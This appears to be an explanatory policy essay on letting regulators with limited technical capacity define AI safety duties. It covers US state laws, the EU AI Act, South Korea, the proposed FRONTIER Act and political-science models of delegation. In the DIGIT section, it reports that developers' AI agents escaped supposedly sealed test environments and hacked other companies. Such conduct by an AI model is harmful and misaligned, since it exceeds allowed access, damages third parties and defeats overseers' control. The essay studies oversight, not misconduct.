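# Letting Regulators with Limited Technical Capacity Define AI Safety Obligations

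## What does it mean to let a regulator define an AI safety duty?

An AI safety duty is a legal obligation on a company to reduce the harm its AI systems might do. Legislatures often write such duties in general words, requiring a company to take "reasonable" care, give a "reasonably understandable" explanation, or do what is "commercially reasonable". They often give a government agency the power to decide what those words require of a particular company at a particular time, a grant that lawyers call delegation. But the agency may know much less about the technology than the companies it regulates.

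### Speed limits and reasonable speeds

A legal duty can be written as an open standard or a specific rule. An open standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", states the duty in general words, and someone settles its content later. A specific rule, such as "do not exceed 70 miles per hour", is precise enough that anyone can check compliance without further judgement. Drivers know the limit before they set out, and speed cameras can do most of the enforcing. Under the open standard, drivers have to consider conditions such as rain and traffic, and a police officer or a judge decides afterwards whether they judged well. But the 70 limit permits dangerous driving on an icy night and forbids some harmless driving on an empty road.

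*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses this distinction between specific rules and open standards, which it calls "principles", to introduce the regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Specific rules give companies more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to comply only with their literal wording. The paper's example is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars met emissions limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. Most real requirements fall between the two, and one law can contain both kinds.

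Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of the two approaches. If the law sets a rule for safe driving, the lawmaker works out once, in advance, what counts as safe, whereas a standard leaves some of that work to every driver and judge. Rules therefore cost more to write and standards cost more to follow and apply, so a rule is worth the extra expense when the same situation comes up often.

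The arithmetic is short. Let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and r and s the costs of applying each of them once. The rule is cheaper overall when the number of occasions n is greater than (R − S) / (s − r). Suppose, with invented figures, that a detailed AI security rule costs $5 million to write and an open standard $200,000, and that working out what the law requires costs $20,000 each time under the rule and $100,000 under the standard. The rule breaks even after 60 occasions. If a handful of companies face the question 20 times a year between them, that takes three years, and if the technology outruns the rule in two, the standard was the cheaper choice. (The sum leaves out the harm that a bad rule does, or that a good one prevents.)

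Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires, so a rule tends to shape conduct more than a standard whose content is decided after they act. For Kaplow, a law is a rule if its content is fixed before people act, whether it is a single number or two hundred pages long. An agency that writes a rule under a vaguely worded statute is turning a standard into a rule, after the legislature has voted and before most of the conduct takes place.

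### One duty from statute to enforcement

A hypothetical US statute requires developers of the most capable AI models to "take reasonable steps to prevent theft of model weights" and lets an agency issue rules to carry this out. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies them gets the model's abilities for a fraction of what the training cost, and can bypass the developer's protections. The legislature has decided that the duty exists, who owes it, and who may specify what it requires. To do this, it needed to know little more than that weights are valuable and that people might steal them.

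The agency must now draft a rule, unless it prefers to leave the statute's wording as it is. Some statutes set a schedule. More often, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), an agency surveys its whole area of responsibility and sets its own priorities. Its staff can talk informally with companies or publish an advance notice asking for information. For a significant rule, they must estimate costs and benefits and consider alternatives, and a White House office reviews the draft.

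Suppose the draft requires two employees to approve any copying of the model's weights and limits how much data the machines that hold them may send out per day. The limit has to be low enough to stop a thief from stealing the whole model in a weekend but high enough for the company to serve its customers. Whoever sets it has to know how large the weights are, how much traffic normal service produces and how attackers work, which makes drafting the most demanding step for an agency short of experts.

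The next step is notice-and-comment rulemaking, the procedure US agencies use to make most binding rules. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* reproduces the governing text, section 553. The agency publishes a notice with its legal authority and the substance of the proposal, then lets interested persons submit written data, views or arguments. Anyone may comment, usually within 30 to 60 days, though agencies may allow 180 or more for complex rules. The agency must base its decision on the record of comments, data and expert opinion, not on how many people favour the rule. On this draft, a developer might object that the daily cap would break its service and attach measurements that nobody outside the company could have made. A security researcher might reply that the cap is five times too loose, and the agency's staff would have to work out who is right.

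If the record contains persuasive new evidence, the agency can revise the draft, publish a second one for comment, or withdraw it. If it goes ahead, it publishes the final rule, states its basis and purpose, answers the major criticisms and explains why it rejected the alternatives. Rules normally take effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days for the most significant ones. An agency with good cause, such as an emergency, can skip the notice and the comments. From the effective date, the rule's definition of "reasonable steps" binds every developer the statute covers.

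A rule requiring two employees to approve a decision raises questions, such as whether both can be on the same team. The agency can answer with guidance, which the US Department of Transportation's *Background on Guidance* defines as interpretations and policy statements that do not legally bind the public. The agency can issue guidance at any time without notice or a comment period, but may not use it to add requirements. It could therefore explain what "two employees" means, but could not use guidance to demand a third. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* records wide agreement that policy statements are nonbinding and less agreement about interpretive rules. Even nonbinding guidance lets a company learn what its inspector thinks. An agency with few staff has reason to prefer guidance because it takes much less work than rulemaking.

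The last step is enforcement. A regulator needs little skill to count approvals in a log, but a great deal to find out whether an engineer can copy weights without going through the log. Companies can also sue, since injured parties may challenge final agency actions in court (Congressional Research Service, 2026). They can argue that the agency exceeded its authority, skipped a required step or acted arbitrarily. A judge who sets the rule aside usually sends it back to the agency, which may have to start again. Judges also limit how broadly an agency may interpret a vague word.

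If the agency had written no rule, each developer would have decided for itself what was reasonable, and the agency would have judged the results afterwards, company by company. Other legal systems, such as the EU's, divide the work differently. The European Commission can supplement legislation itself, while European standards bodies write technical documents called harmonised standards. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply.

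### What an agency needs to know, and how it finds out

Technical capacity is an agency's ability to understand and test the technology it regulates. An agency first needs staff who have run or attacked large computer systems, and hiring them depends on pay. Schuett and colleagues point out that frontier developers employ many of the leading safety researchers and offer much higher salaries than other research institutions.

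To test a large model, a regulator's staff need computing power, software and skill in elicitation, which means using prompts, added tools and further training to bring out abilities that a model does not show at first. They cannot learn how a company stores the weights by sending questions to a finished model, so they also need legal powers to demand documents, logs and perhaps entry to the building. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) treat several of these needs as unsolved research problems, including how to give outsiders computing resources and access to models. They observe that people trying to govern AI often lack the information to tell whether they should intervene and the tools to carry out what they decide. They give the example of watermarking, the hidden marking of AI-generated content, which policymakers took up while it was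 still unclear whether existing methods could do what they wanted.

An agency can make up for some of this by hiring consultants or asking academics, but someone on its own staff must still be able to judge their advice. That person has to recognize, for example, that the consultant who calls the daily cap workable has done the measurements, and that the one who calls it absurd works mostly for developers.

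Capacity also varies by subject. Schuett and colleagues think government is fairly well placed to define duties for securing model weights, because national security experts already know a lot about sophisticated thieves, including foreign states, and some of that knowledge is classified. Government is less well placed to define tests for dangerous abilities, because the best way to elicit an ability can differ from one model to the next, and the developer's employees know their model best. The agency in the invented example is therefore better placed than many real ones would be.

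### Capture, delay and technically uninformed rules

Critics of delegating to a thinly staffed agency fear that companies will capture it, that it will take too long, or that it will write rules that make no technical sense. A weak rule on model weights could result from any of these problems, so it matters what evidence would show which one caused it.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry causes a lasting shift in its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Suppose a draft rule caps outbound data so tightly that copying a model's weights would take a year, but after developers lobby, the final cap allows it in a weekend. The rule has moved towards industry, but calling this capture also requires showing that the developers' pressure caused the change, that the public is worse off, and that later decisions keep favoring industry. If the developers showed that the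 tighter cap would shut down their service, and security experts with no stake in the matter agreed, then the agency changed the rule because it learned something, which isn't capture. Evidence of which occurred can be found in successive drafts, comments, meeting records and officials' careers.

Delay is easier to measure, because it can be counted in months. One kind runs from the day the duty begins to apply, or from the legislature's deadline if there is one, to the day companies have a final rule to follow. Another runs from when a rule stops fitting the technology to when the agency amends it, which requires another round of notice and comment. If a cap was sensible in its first year but useless by its third, the problem is delay, even if it looks like ignorance. Delay can have many causes, including staff shortages and industry lawsuits, and counting the months doesn't show which one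 is responsible.

A technically uninformed rule rests on a mistake that competent specialists could have pointed out when it was written. For example, an agency might cap the data leaving each machine but overlook that a thief can take data from fifty machines at once. Signs of such a rule are that companies cannot comply with it, or that they can comply fully without making theft any harder.

The pattern of an agency's mistakes and its record can help to distinguish ignorance from capture. An ignorant agency should make some rules too strict and others too lax, whereas a captured one should err in favour of the industry, or of its biggest members, who may welcome a strict rule that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse if a commenter had explained the problem of the fifty machines and the agency dismissed the comment to the developers' benefit, though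 an agency that cannot judge advice might honestly have failed to see that the commenter was right. The hardest case is an agency that gets nearly all its facts from the companies, because its mistakes will favour them even if nobody applies pressure. If the companies chose what to tell the agency to produce that result, they caused the shift, and it meets the definition of capture if it lasts, but this would be difficult to prove.

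### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues made an early case for delegating to regulators despite their limited technical capacity. They proposed that lawmakers begin with broad duities, such as reducing risk from frontier systems to an acceptable level, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor developers' compliance. As good practice emerges and regulators learn, more of the duties should become specific rules. Oversight could involve developers submitting a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before release. It might even involve regulators working permanently in developers' offices.

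Under the proposal, how specific a duty should be depends on the safety practice. Of the nine practices considered from a UK government list, reporting information about models could already be covered by quite specific duties, and securing model weights by moderately specific ones. Duties to test for dangerous abilities should stay abstract, since there was no settled best practice in 2024. US nuclear regulation went the other way. It began with detailed rules, but the regulator found them burdensome and unable to prevent major accidents, and moved towards principles from the 1990s. However, AI regulators start with less expertise than the industry, while nuclear regulators started with more because nuclear power came out of the military.

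Under this plan, the developer first defines a duty and the regulator then assesses that definition. The plan therefore depends heavily on one of the seven assumptions that Schuett and colleagues list, that assessing a company's safety practice is significantly easier than specifying one. This is plausible up to a point. An official who would never have thought of capping outgoing data might well recognise a good cap in a developer's plan. But omissions are harder to notice, and a reviewer who has never considered fifty machines will not notice that the plan fails to address them. Schuett and colleagues answer that regulators can ask independent experts for help when they lack the knowledge themselves, but the agency would still need someone who can tell good advice from bad.

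They also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, but concede that it is unclear which approach this favours, because companies that cannot be trusted to interpret a broad principle may also exploit loopholes in a precise rule. They propose close oversight, which requires money and staff. If a legislature enacts the broad duty without funding that oversight, developers will in practice define the duty themselves.

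## Which AI duties are undefined, and who must define them?

The newest AI safety laws are exact about who must comply and by when, but vague about how safe a model has to be. A company can work out whether it trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, whether its revenue passed $500 million last year, and whether 72 hours have passed since an incident. In New York and California, the developer largely decides for itself how safe its model must be. In the EU, the developer decides under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office, and in South Korea the government fills in details by decree. A bill in the US Congress would leave much of the work to a Commerce Department official whose position does not exist yet.

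### New York and California leave the content to developers

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reached its final form in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer with a model above the 10^26 line and more than $500 million in annual revenue must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of their developer or user.

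The framework must describe how the developer follows "industry consensus best practices" and how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally". None of these phrases has a numerical threshold, so it is unclear whether 200 employees using an unreleased model every day counts as extensive use, or how often a safeguard may fail before it stops being adequate. The developer only has to describe how it handles such questions, and its own answers then bind it. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

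This rewards modest promises. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test every model before release, and skips the test once. Another promises to use outside experts where it sees fit, and never uses them. The first has broken the law, but the second probably hasn't. Publication partly counters this incentive, since journalists, customers and legislators can compare the two documents. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a company may be willing to accept the bad publicity from a weak framework.

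New York nearly imposed a much less defined duty. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment could have directed an agency to define "unreasonable", but it instead dropped the prohibition and brought the Act close to California's law.

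California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). Its framework requirements use the same language as New York's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York. The more relevant difference is that California gave nobody broad power to define the law's terms. DWT notes that the responsible agency has no general rulemaking authority. The state's technology department can recommend changes to some definitions each year, but the legislature then has to act on them. Until a court or the legislature decides what counts as adequate mitigation, Californians will have to rely on the developer's view.

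New York created the Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) office inside its Department of Financial Services and let it make rules "as needed". DIGIT could define extensive internal use or specify how much detail "in detail" requires. It would have more trouble setting a minimum level of safety, because a rule has to carry out the statute that authorizes it, and the Act's duties are to describe, publish, report and keep to a framework.

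DIGIT's most useful power may be the power to add reporting requirements. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, mentions several cases in which developers' AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. Under the Act, a loss of control or a theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer whose agent hacked another company's servers and hurt nobody would therefore usually have nothing to report, unless the agent had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, or the damage itself was catastrophic. However, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* cites a power to impose "additional reporting or publication requirements to facilitate safety and transparency". DIGIT could plausibly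 use it to require reports of escapes and thefts that injure no one, and would need only modest technical knowledge.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, covers state and international rules up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. New York's legislators wrote in the Act that major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks. A legislature needs little expertise to copy what companies already do, but it gets roughly the level of safety those companies had already chosen. The law adds penalties and covers companies that had lagged behind, which has some value, but it doesn't settle who should define the duties that remain undefined.

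New York may go further. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version with more authority for regulators to scrutinise how companies develop models, audits by state-licensed independent bodies, and possible limits on computing power. Each would require the state to exercise much more judgement than the current Act does.

### Illinois, the EU and South Korea bring in someone else

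Illinois's law, SB 315, adds audits. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* treats it as the third part of an apparently coordinated set, after California's transparency rules and New York's oversight office, with shared scope, definitions and core obligations. An audit helps with broken promises, because an outsider checks what the company did, but it helps much less with weak promises if the auditor judges the company by its own framework.

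The same work predicts that developers will tend to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as many did with the EU's privacy law. If that is right, a definition that DIGIT, a small office, writes for New York could govern practice across the country.

The EU's AI Act states its duties in open-ended terms. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", test their models with tools "reflecting the state of the art", and maintain "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Unlike New York's framework duty, these duties apply regardless of what the company has promised, so a provider that faithfully followed a careless policy of its own could still be in breach.

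The AI Office organised a code of practice to spell out what the Act's terms mean. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and it was published in July 2025. Providers who sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those who don't, such as Meta, which declined, have to show it some other way. The code is far more detailed than the Act about process, but it leaves signatories to decide the central question of when a systemic risk is acceptable. Each signatory sets and justifies its own criteria, and may not proceed if the risk fails them. The AI Office can object that the criteria are too lax, but to win that argument it needs its own view of what risk is acceptable.

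Since August 2026 the Commission has had powers to back such an objection. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through an interface or the source code, appoint independent experts to do so, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the code of practice proved inadequate, the Commission could replace it with binding common rules. The Act's separate requirements for high-risk uses, such as an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", depend on harmonised standards, which are late.

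South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, splits the job of defining duties among the statute, a presidential decree and the Ministry of Science and ICT. The statute requires operators of very large AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life. The decree sets the threshold for those systems, again at 10^26 calculations, and the ministry publishes the details of how to comply. Operators of "high-impact" systems, used in fields such as health care and lending, must also explain results as far as is technically feasible, a standard that becomes easier or harder to meet as interpretability research progresses. The ministry announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), so a company that disagreed with the ministry's reading would risk very little by waiting.

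### The FRONTIER Act: benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), introduced in the U.S. House by Representative Jay Obernolte, comes closest to defining how safe is safe enough. The July 2026 text defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of both. Its definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as New York's.

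A model passes a cost-benefit test if its expected benefit exceeds the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause. For example, a model might have $13 billion of expected benefits and a possible catastrophe that kills 10,000 people. US agencies commonly value a life saved at around $13 million, which makes the loss $130 billion. The model then passes as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 10 per cent. Few people would call a 9 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths acceptable, and aviation and nuclear safety regulators would not consider it.

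The definition also compares total expected harm with total benefit. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent and a $20 million safeguard would halve it. The safeguard would prevent $5.2 billion of expected harm, so leaving it out would be hard to defend in an ordinary negligence case, where a judge may well compare the cost of a further precaution with the harm it prevents. But the model meets the bill's definition without the safeguard, because its expected harm of $10.4 billion is less than its benefit of $13 billion. The official who carries out the Act could soften both results, for example by reading "ensure" as a demand for a wide margin of safety, but nothing in the definition requires that reading.

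The bill also leaves open whether benefits mean the developer's profits, the gains to users or the gains to everyone, and over how many years to count them. Whoever chooses the probability of catastrophe largely determines the result. If the developer puts it at 0.1 per cent and a critic puts it at 5 per cent, their estimates of expected harm differ by a factor of fifty, however carefully they calculate the rest.

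The bill relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs) rather than directly ordering developers to reach acceptable levels. IVOs are private bodies that Commerce would license to assess the largest developers at least every six months. Before granting a licence, the official must find every element of an applicant's plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels. The IVO then applies its plan to the developer, recommends corrections, and gives an opinion on the developer's response. Congress therefore leaves the official to define "acceptable levels", and the official leaves part of that task to the IVO. The developer faces penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to report, but whether it must follow the IVO's advice depends on rules that Commerce has yet to write.

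Not every company faces all of this. U.S. House of Representatives drafters set three tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register |
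| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also retain an IVO |

The official may raise these thresholds by rule but may not lower them. This is odd because the bill also directs the official to set them to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in efficiency. If better methods let someone train a dangerous model with a third of the computing power, the official could have evidence of the problem and still need a new Act of Congress to lower the threshold.

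### What the official would need to know in 180 days

The official is a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, rules for licensing IVOs, and criteria for when a change to a model or framework is big enough to trigger further duties. All three must go through notice and comment. By the same deadline, the Under Secretary must also set up confidential channels for incident reports and risk summaries.

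A 60-day comment period leaves 120 days to appoint the official, hire staff, draft the rules, get them through White House review and answer the comments. And the clock starts on enactment, whether or not there is an Under Secretary. For the framework rule alone, the work would include finding out at least the following:

| Wording in the July text | What the official would have to learn |
|---|---|
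| "risk thresholds" for dangerous capabilities | How well a model must do on a given test before it could help someone build a weapon, and whether the test brings out everything the model can do |
| Assistance "that is not publicly available" | How far a determined amateur can already get with textbooks, papers and a search engine |
| "effectiveness of such mitigation" | How often safeguards fail against skilled people who keep trying for weeks |
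| "Cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights" | How developers store and serve their models, and what foreign intelligence services can do |
| Whether to "internally utilize" a model | What developers do with unreleased models, and which systems those models can reach |
| "substantial modification" | Which new tools, features or fine-tuning services change a model's abilities enough to need a fresh assessment |

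Developers hold most of this information, and some of it changes with every model. The official could probably write a decent rule on weight security within the deadline, with help from the government's security experts. Setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities looks much harder, because the official would have to pick the tests and decide what score is too high.

The rule has to "address each of the requirements" that the bill lists for frameworks, but the bill does not fix how demanding the rule must be. An office with ten people could meet the deadline by restating the headings and requiring every developer to discuss each one, which would add almost nothing. The bill calls for a review at least once a year, so the office could add substance later, when it has more staff. It might not, because by then developers will have built their procedures around the minimal rule.

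If the official misses the deadline, the effect depends on the duty. Large developers must publish a framework one year after enactment, even if no rule says what it should contain. The duty to retain an IVO starts only a year after Commerce first licenses one with capacity for clients, so a late licensing rule postpones that duty by the same length of time. A developer that disliked the IVO regime would therefore have a reason to make the licensing rulemaking slow and contentious.

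The Secretary of Commerce would hold a separate emergency power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals, and violations would cost up to $10 million a day. To make a final finding, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment if the department has published methods that bear on the question. A department that has published no methods can skip the assessment. This may be a sensible concession to urgency, but it also means that the less technical work the department does in advance, the less it has to do before it shuts down a product worth billions. (If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary has to produce adequate evidence, so a bare hunch would not survive for long.)

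If Congress passed this draft bill, states could not adopt or enforce laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in third-party auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reads the bill as turning the states' shared template into a single federal framework and displacing other state law. DIGIT would then have little left to define. The bill does not define "new", so New York could argue that obligations already in force are not new, and a court would have to decide.

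Revisions to the July text followed in November 2026. By then, there was also an outline for a SAFE AI Act, and senators were discussing a duty of care for AI developers. A general duty of care would be the most open-ended standard in this group, and judges could apply it without any agency's involvement.

### Who would do the defining

New York announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company and teaches the subject at Fordham Law School. Spangler's account of the announcement includes no budget, salary or target for further hiring. A compliance lawyer is a reasonable first hire for a statute that mostly concerns documents and deadlines, but the office will need people with other expertise to judge whether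 a developer's threshold for biological weapons is sensible.

The office should at least be able to pay for the staff it needs, because the Act charges large developers a share each of all the direct and indirect costs of running the regime. If the office employed 30 people at a cost of $10 million a year, and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million. That is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and much less for the larger ones. Industry funding can make a regulator timid, but these payments are compulsory, so a developer cannot withhold them in protest at a rule. The office can also borrow some expertise from its parent department, which DWT points out has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade.

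Access is the weaker point. DIGIT receives incident reports and, every three months, summaries of developers' own assessments of the risk from internal use of their models. The reporting provisions give it no right to test a model or enter a building, so most of what it knows will come from developers.

Attorney General Letitia James enforces the Act, and on 17 November she announced a dedicated AI unit. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) describes the unit's work as enforcing state AI laws, investigating potential harms and helping to develop policy. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that DIGIT had by then opened registration for large developers. New York therefore has one office to interpret the Act and another to sue under it, and both need staff who can read evaluation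 reports.

California's Office of Emergency Services has less to interpret. It is mainly a disaster agency, with long experience of fires and earthquakes, and SB 53 makes it a recipient of reports about AI. The law set no staffing level for that work. The arrangement makes sense if the aim is to have someone available at any hour to receive a warning, but it wouldn't if California later asked the same office to define adequate mitigation.

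At the federal level, the July text of the FRONTIER Act appropriates no money and creates no special authority to hire quickly or pay more. Its only fee covers the cost of registering developers, the cheapest part of the regime. New York has a lighter task and can bill developers for all of it, while the Under Secretary would have to write the rules, license the IVOs and read their reports with whatever money Congress provided separately.

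Commerce has one body with relevant skills, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. The bill does not mention it. CAISI's staff have tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements dating from August 2024, so they have experience with elicitation that few other officials have. But the institute started small, with up to $10 million from Congress for fiscal year 2024, less than a frontier developer can spend on a single training run. Pay is another obstacle, since the ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, when leading developers were advertising research jobs at $300,000 or more, excluding shares.

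When the European Commission set up the AI Office in May 2024, it planned for the office to have more than 140 staff. That number includes lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office also handles research funding and industrial policy, so the group that can evaluate a frontier model is much smaller. The office has far stronger powers of access than the American bodies, since it can compel a provider to give access to a model and can bring in outside experts to examine it, but it is short of people to use these powers.

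The UK AI Security Institute has nearly the reverse problem, because it has technical expertise but no power to make rules. It grew out of a taskforce that the British government launched in 2023 with £100 million, and it has advertised salaries of up to £145,000, unusually high for the civil service. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, who had tested several leading models before release. Developers can decline to have their models tested.

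## When does it make sense to delegate to an agency that knows less?

New and thinly staffed offices like DIGIT will probably write some bad rules, but legislators might write worse ones. Political scientists have built several models of when each is the better choice.

### Make or buy

*The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) compares Congress to a company deciding whether to make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. If members write the details into the statute, they spend time they could have used to win votes, and they rely on committees that trade favours and often lack expertise. If they leave the details to an agency, they gain its expertise but lose some control, because its officials also respond to the president, the courts and interest groups. Members delegate up to the point where the drawbacks of the two options balance.

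Airline safety is an easy case for delegation. It is highly technical, and members of Congress get little credit for safe flights. Congress and the president want much the same thing, and everyone can see when the agency fails. Tax law is also complicated, but Congress writes it in great detail because members gain too much from granting tax breaks to leave that to an agency.

Epstein and O'Halloran therefore predict that Congress will delegate more when a subject is complex and when the president, who appoints the heads of agencies, shares its goals. To test this, they examined 257 important US laws from 1947 to 1992 and found that, on average, 28 per cent of a law's main provisions gave the executive discretion. After adjusting for constraints such as deadlines, reporting duties and appeals, their measure of discretion averaged 18 per cent. This is some evidence against the view that Congress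 simply abdicates, though counting provisions gives a clause about paperwork the same weight as one that lets an agency define "reasonable".

AI safety looks a lot like airline safety, but its failures can be much harder to see. A developer's weak safeguard may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it, so Congress could take years to learn that its agency was doing badly. The theory also predicts what legislators seeking re-election will do, which may differ from what is good for the public.

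### How much does the agency have to know?

Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that the right strictness for an AI security rule lies between 2 and 8 on a scale, and legislators think every value in that range is equally likely. The loss from a bad rule is the square of its distance from the right value, so a rule that is off by 2 does four times as much damage as one that is off by 1. If the legislature writes a specific rule into the statute, its best choice is 5, the middle of the range. Its expected loss is then V, the variance of the unknown right value, which is 3 here.

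An agency might find out the right value, which it does with probability q. But it may also have different goals, and this one prefers a rule b points laxer than the legislature would want. If it learns the facts, the legislature loses b². If it doesn't, the agency aims b points below the middle, and the legislature loses b² + V. The average loss is

b² + (1 − q)V

and delegation beats the fixed rule when b² is smaller than qV. With b = 1 and V = 3, q must exceed 1/3. An agency that learns the facts half the time brings the loss down to 2.5, while one that learns them a fifth of the time raises it to 3.4. If b = 2, delegation never pays, because even a perfectly informed agency would cost the legislature 4.

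So the agency can know far less than the companies it regulates and still be worth having, provided it learns enough that the legislature doesn't know. The benefit of delegating depends on qV, the part of the legislature's uncertainty that the agency can remove, so high uncertainty alone doesn't justify delegation. Suppose rapid progress in AI triples V from 3 to 9 but cuts q from 0.5 to 0.1 because the agency's staff can't keep up. Then qV falls from 1.5 to 0.9, and delegation is no longer worthwhile even though legislators are more uncertain than before. But the rise in V also makes expertise more valuable, since raising q by 0.1 now adds 0.9 to qV instead of 0.3.

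### Agencies that miss what they aim at

The example assumes that an agency can carry out whatever it decides. Huber and McCarty (2004), in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, study governments where it often can't. A companion chapter, Huber and McCarty's *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, adapts the idea to the United States. In its model, the legislature passes a statute that sets upper and lower bounds on policy, and the president signs or vetoes it. An official then tries to carry it out, but the result lands a random distance, up to Ω, from where the official aimed. Ω is larger for less competent agencies. If the result falls outside the statute's bounds, the official may be caught and penalized. Politicians see only the result, so an official who tried to comply and failed faces the same penalty as one who ignored the law.

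Errors do damage directly, which Huber and McCarty call the efficiency effect. With squared losses and their assumptions about how errors spread, the average cost is Ω²/6. In the example above, errors of up to 3 points would add 1.5 to the loss, so the agency that learned the facts half the time would now cost the legislature 4. (If the same staff would enforce the legislature's own rule just as badly, the extra cost falls on both options and cancels out.)

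The other effect concerns incentives. An accurate official who aims a little outside the law greatly increases the chance of getting caught. For an inaccurate one, luck largely decides whether the result is legal, so aiming outside the law adds little risk and the official might as well aim for what he or she prefers. When the expected penalty is fairly small, the furthest that a statute can pull an official from that preference is

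γδ / [2(1 − β − γ)Ω]

where δ is the penalty and γ is the chance of getting caught. In the model, γ is also the chance that courts or congressional oversight move policy to where the legislature wants it, and β is the chance that the president moves it to where he or she wants it. If β and γ are both 0.2, the penalty is 6 and errors reach 2 points, the law can pull the official half a point. If errors reach 4 points, it can pull only a quarter of a point.

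Huber and McCarty (2004) conclude that politicians have to give a weak agency more latitude, because officials who can't reliably follow detailed instructions have less reason to try. If Congress told a ten-person office exactly how to test frontier models, the office might make only a token effort to comply and do what it would have done anyway. Politicians may also decide that a new law isn't worth passing. Huber and McCarty add that politicians can get stuck, with little incentive to reform either a weak bureaucracy or the courts that might discipline it.

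The chapter offers limited historical evidence in support. Congress made about 240 changes to the US Code every two years in the decade before the civil service reform of 1883, and about 340 in the decade after. By 1920, when the reform covered 80 per cent of federal workers, the figure had passed 1,300. Huber and McCarty rightly don't treat this as proof that the reform caused the increase, since the country and its economy were also growing quickly. Their model also assumes that officials and politicians know equally well which policies would work, so it doesn't cover cases where companies know more than either.

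### Agencies that learn from the companies they regulate

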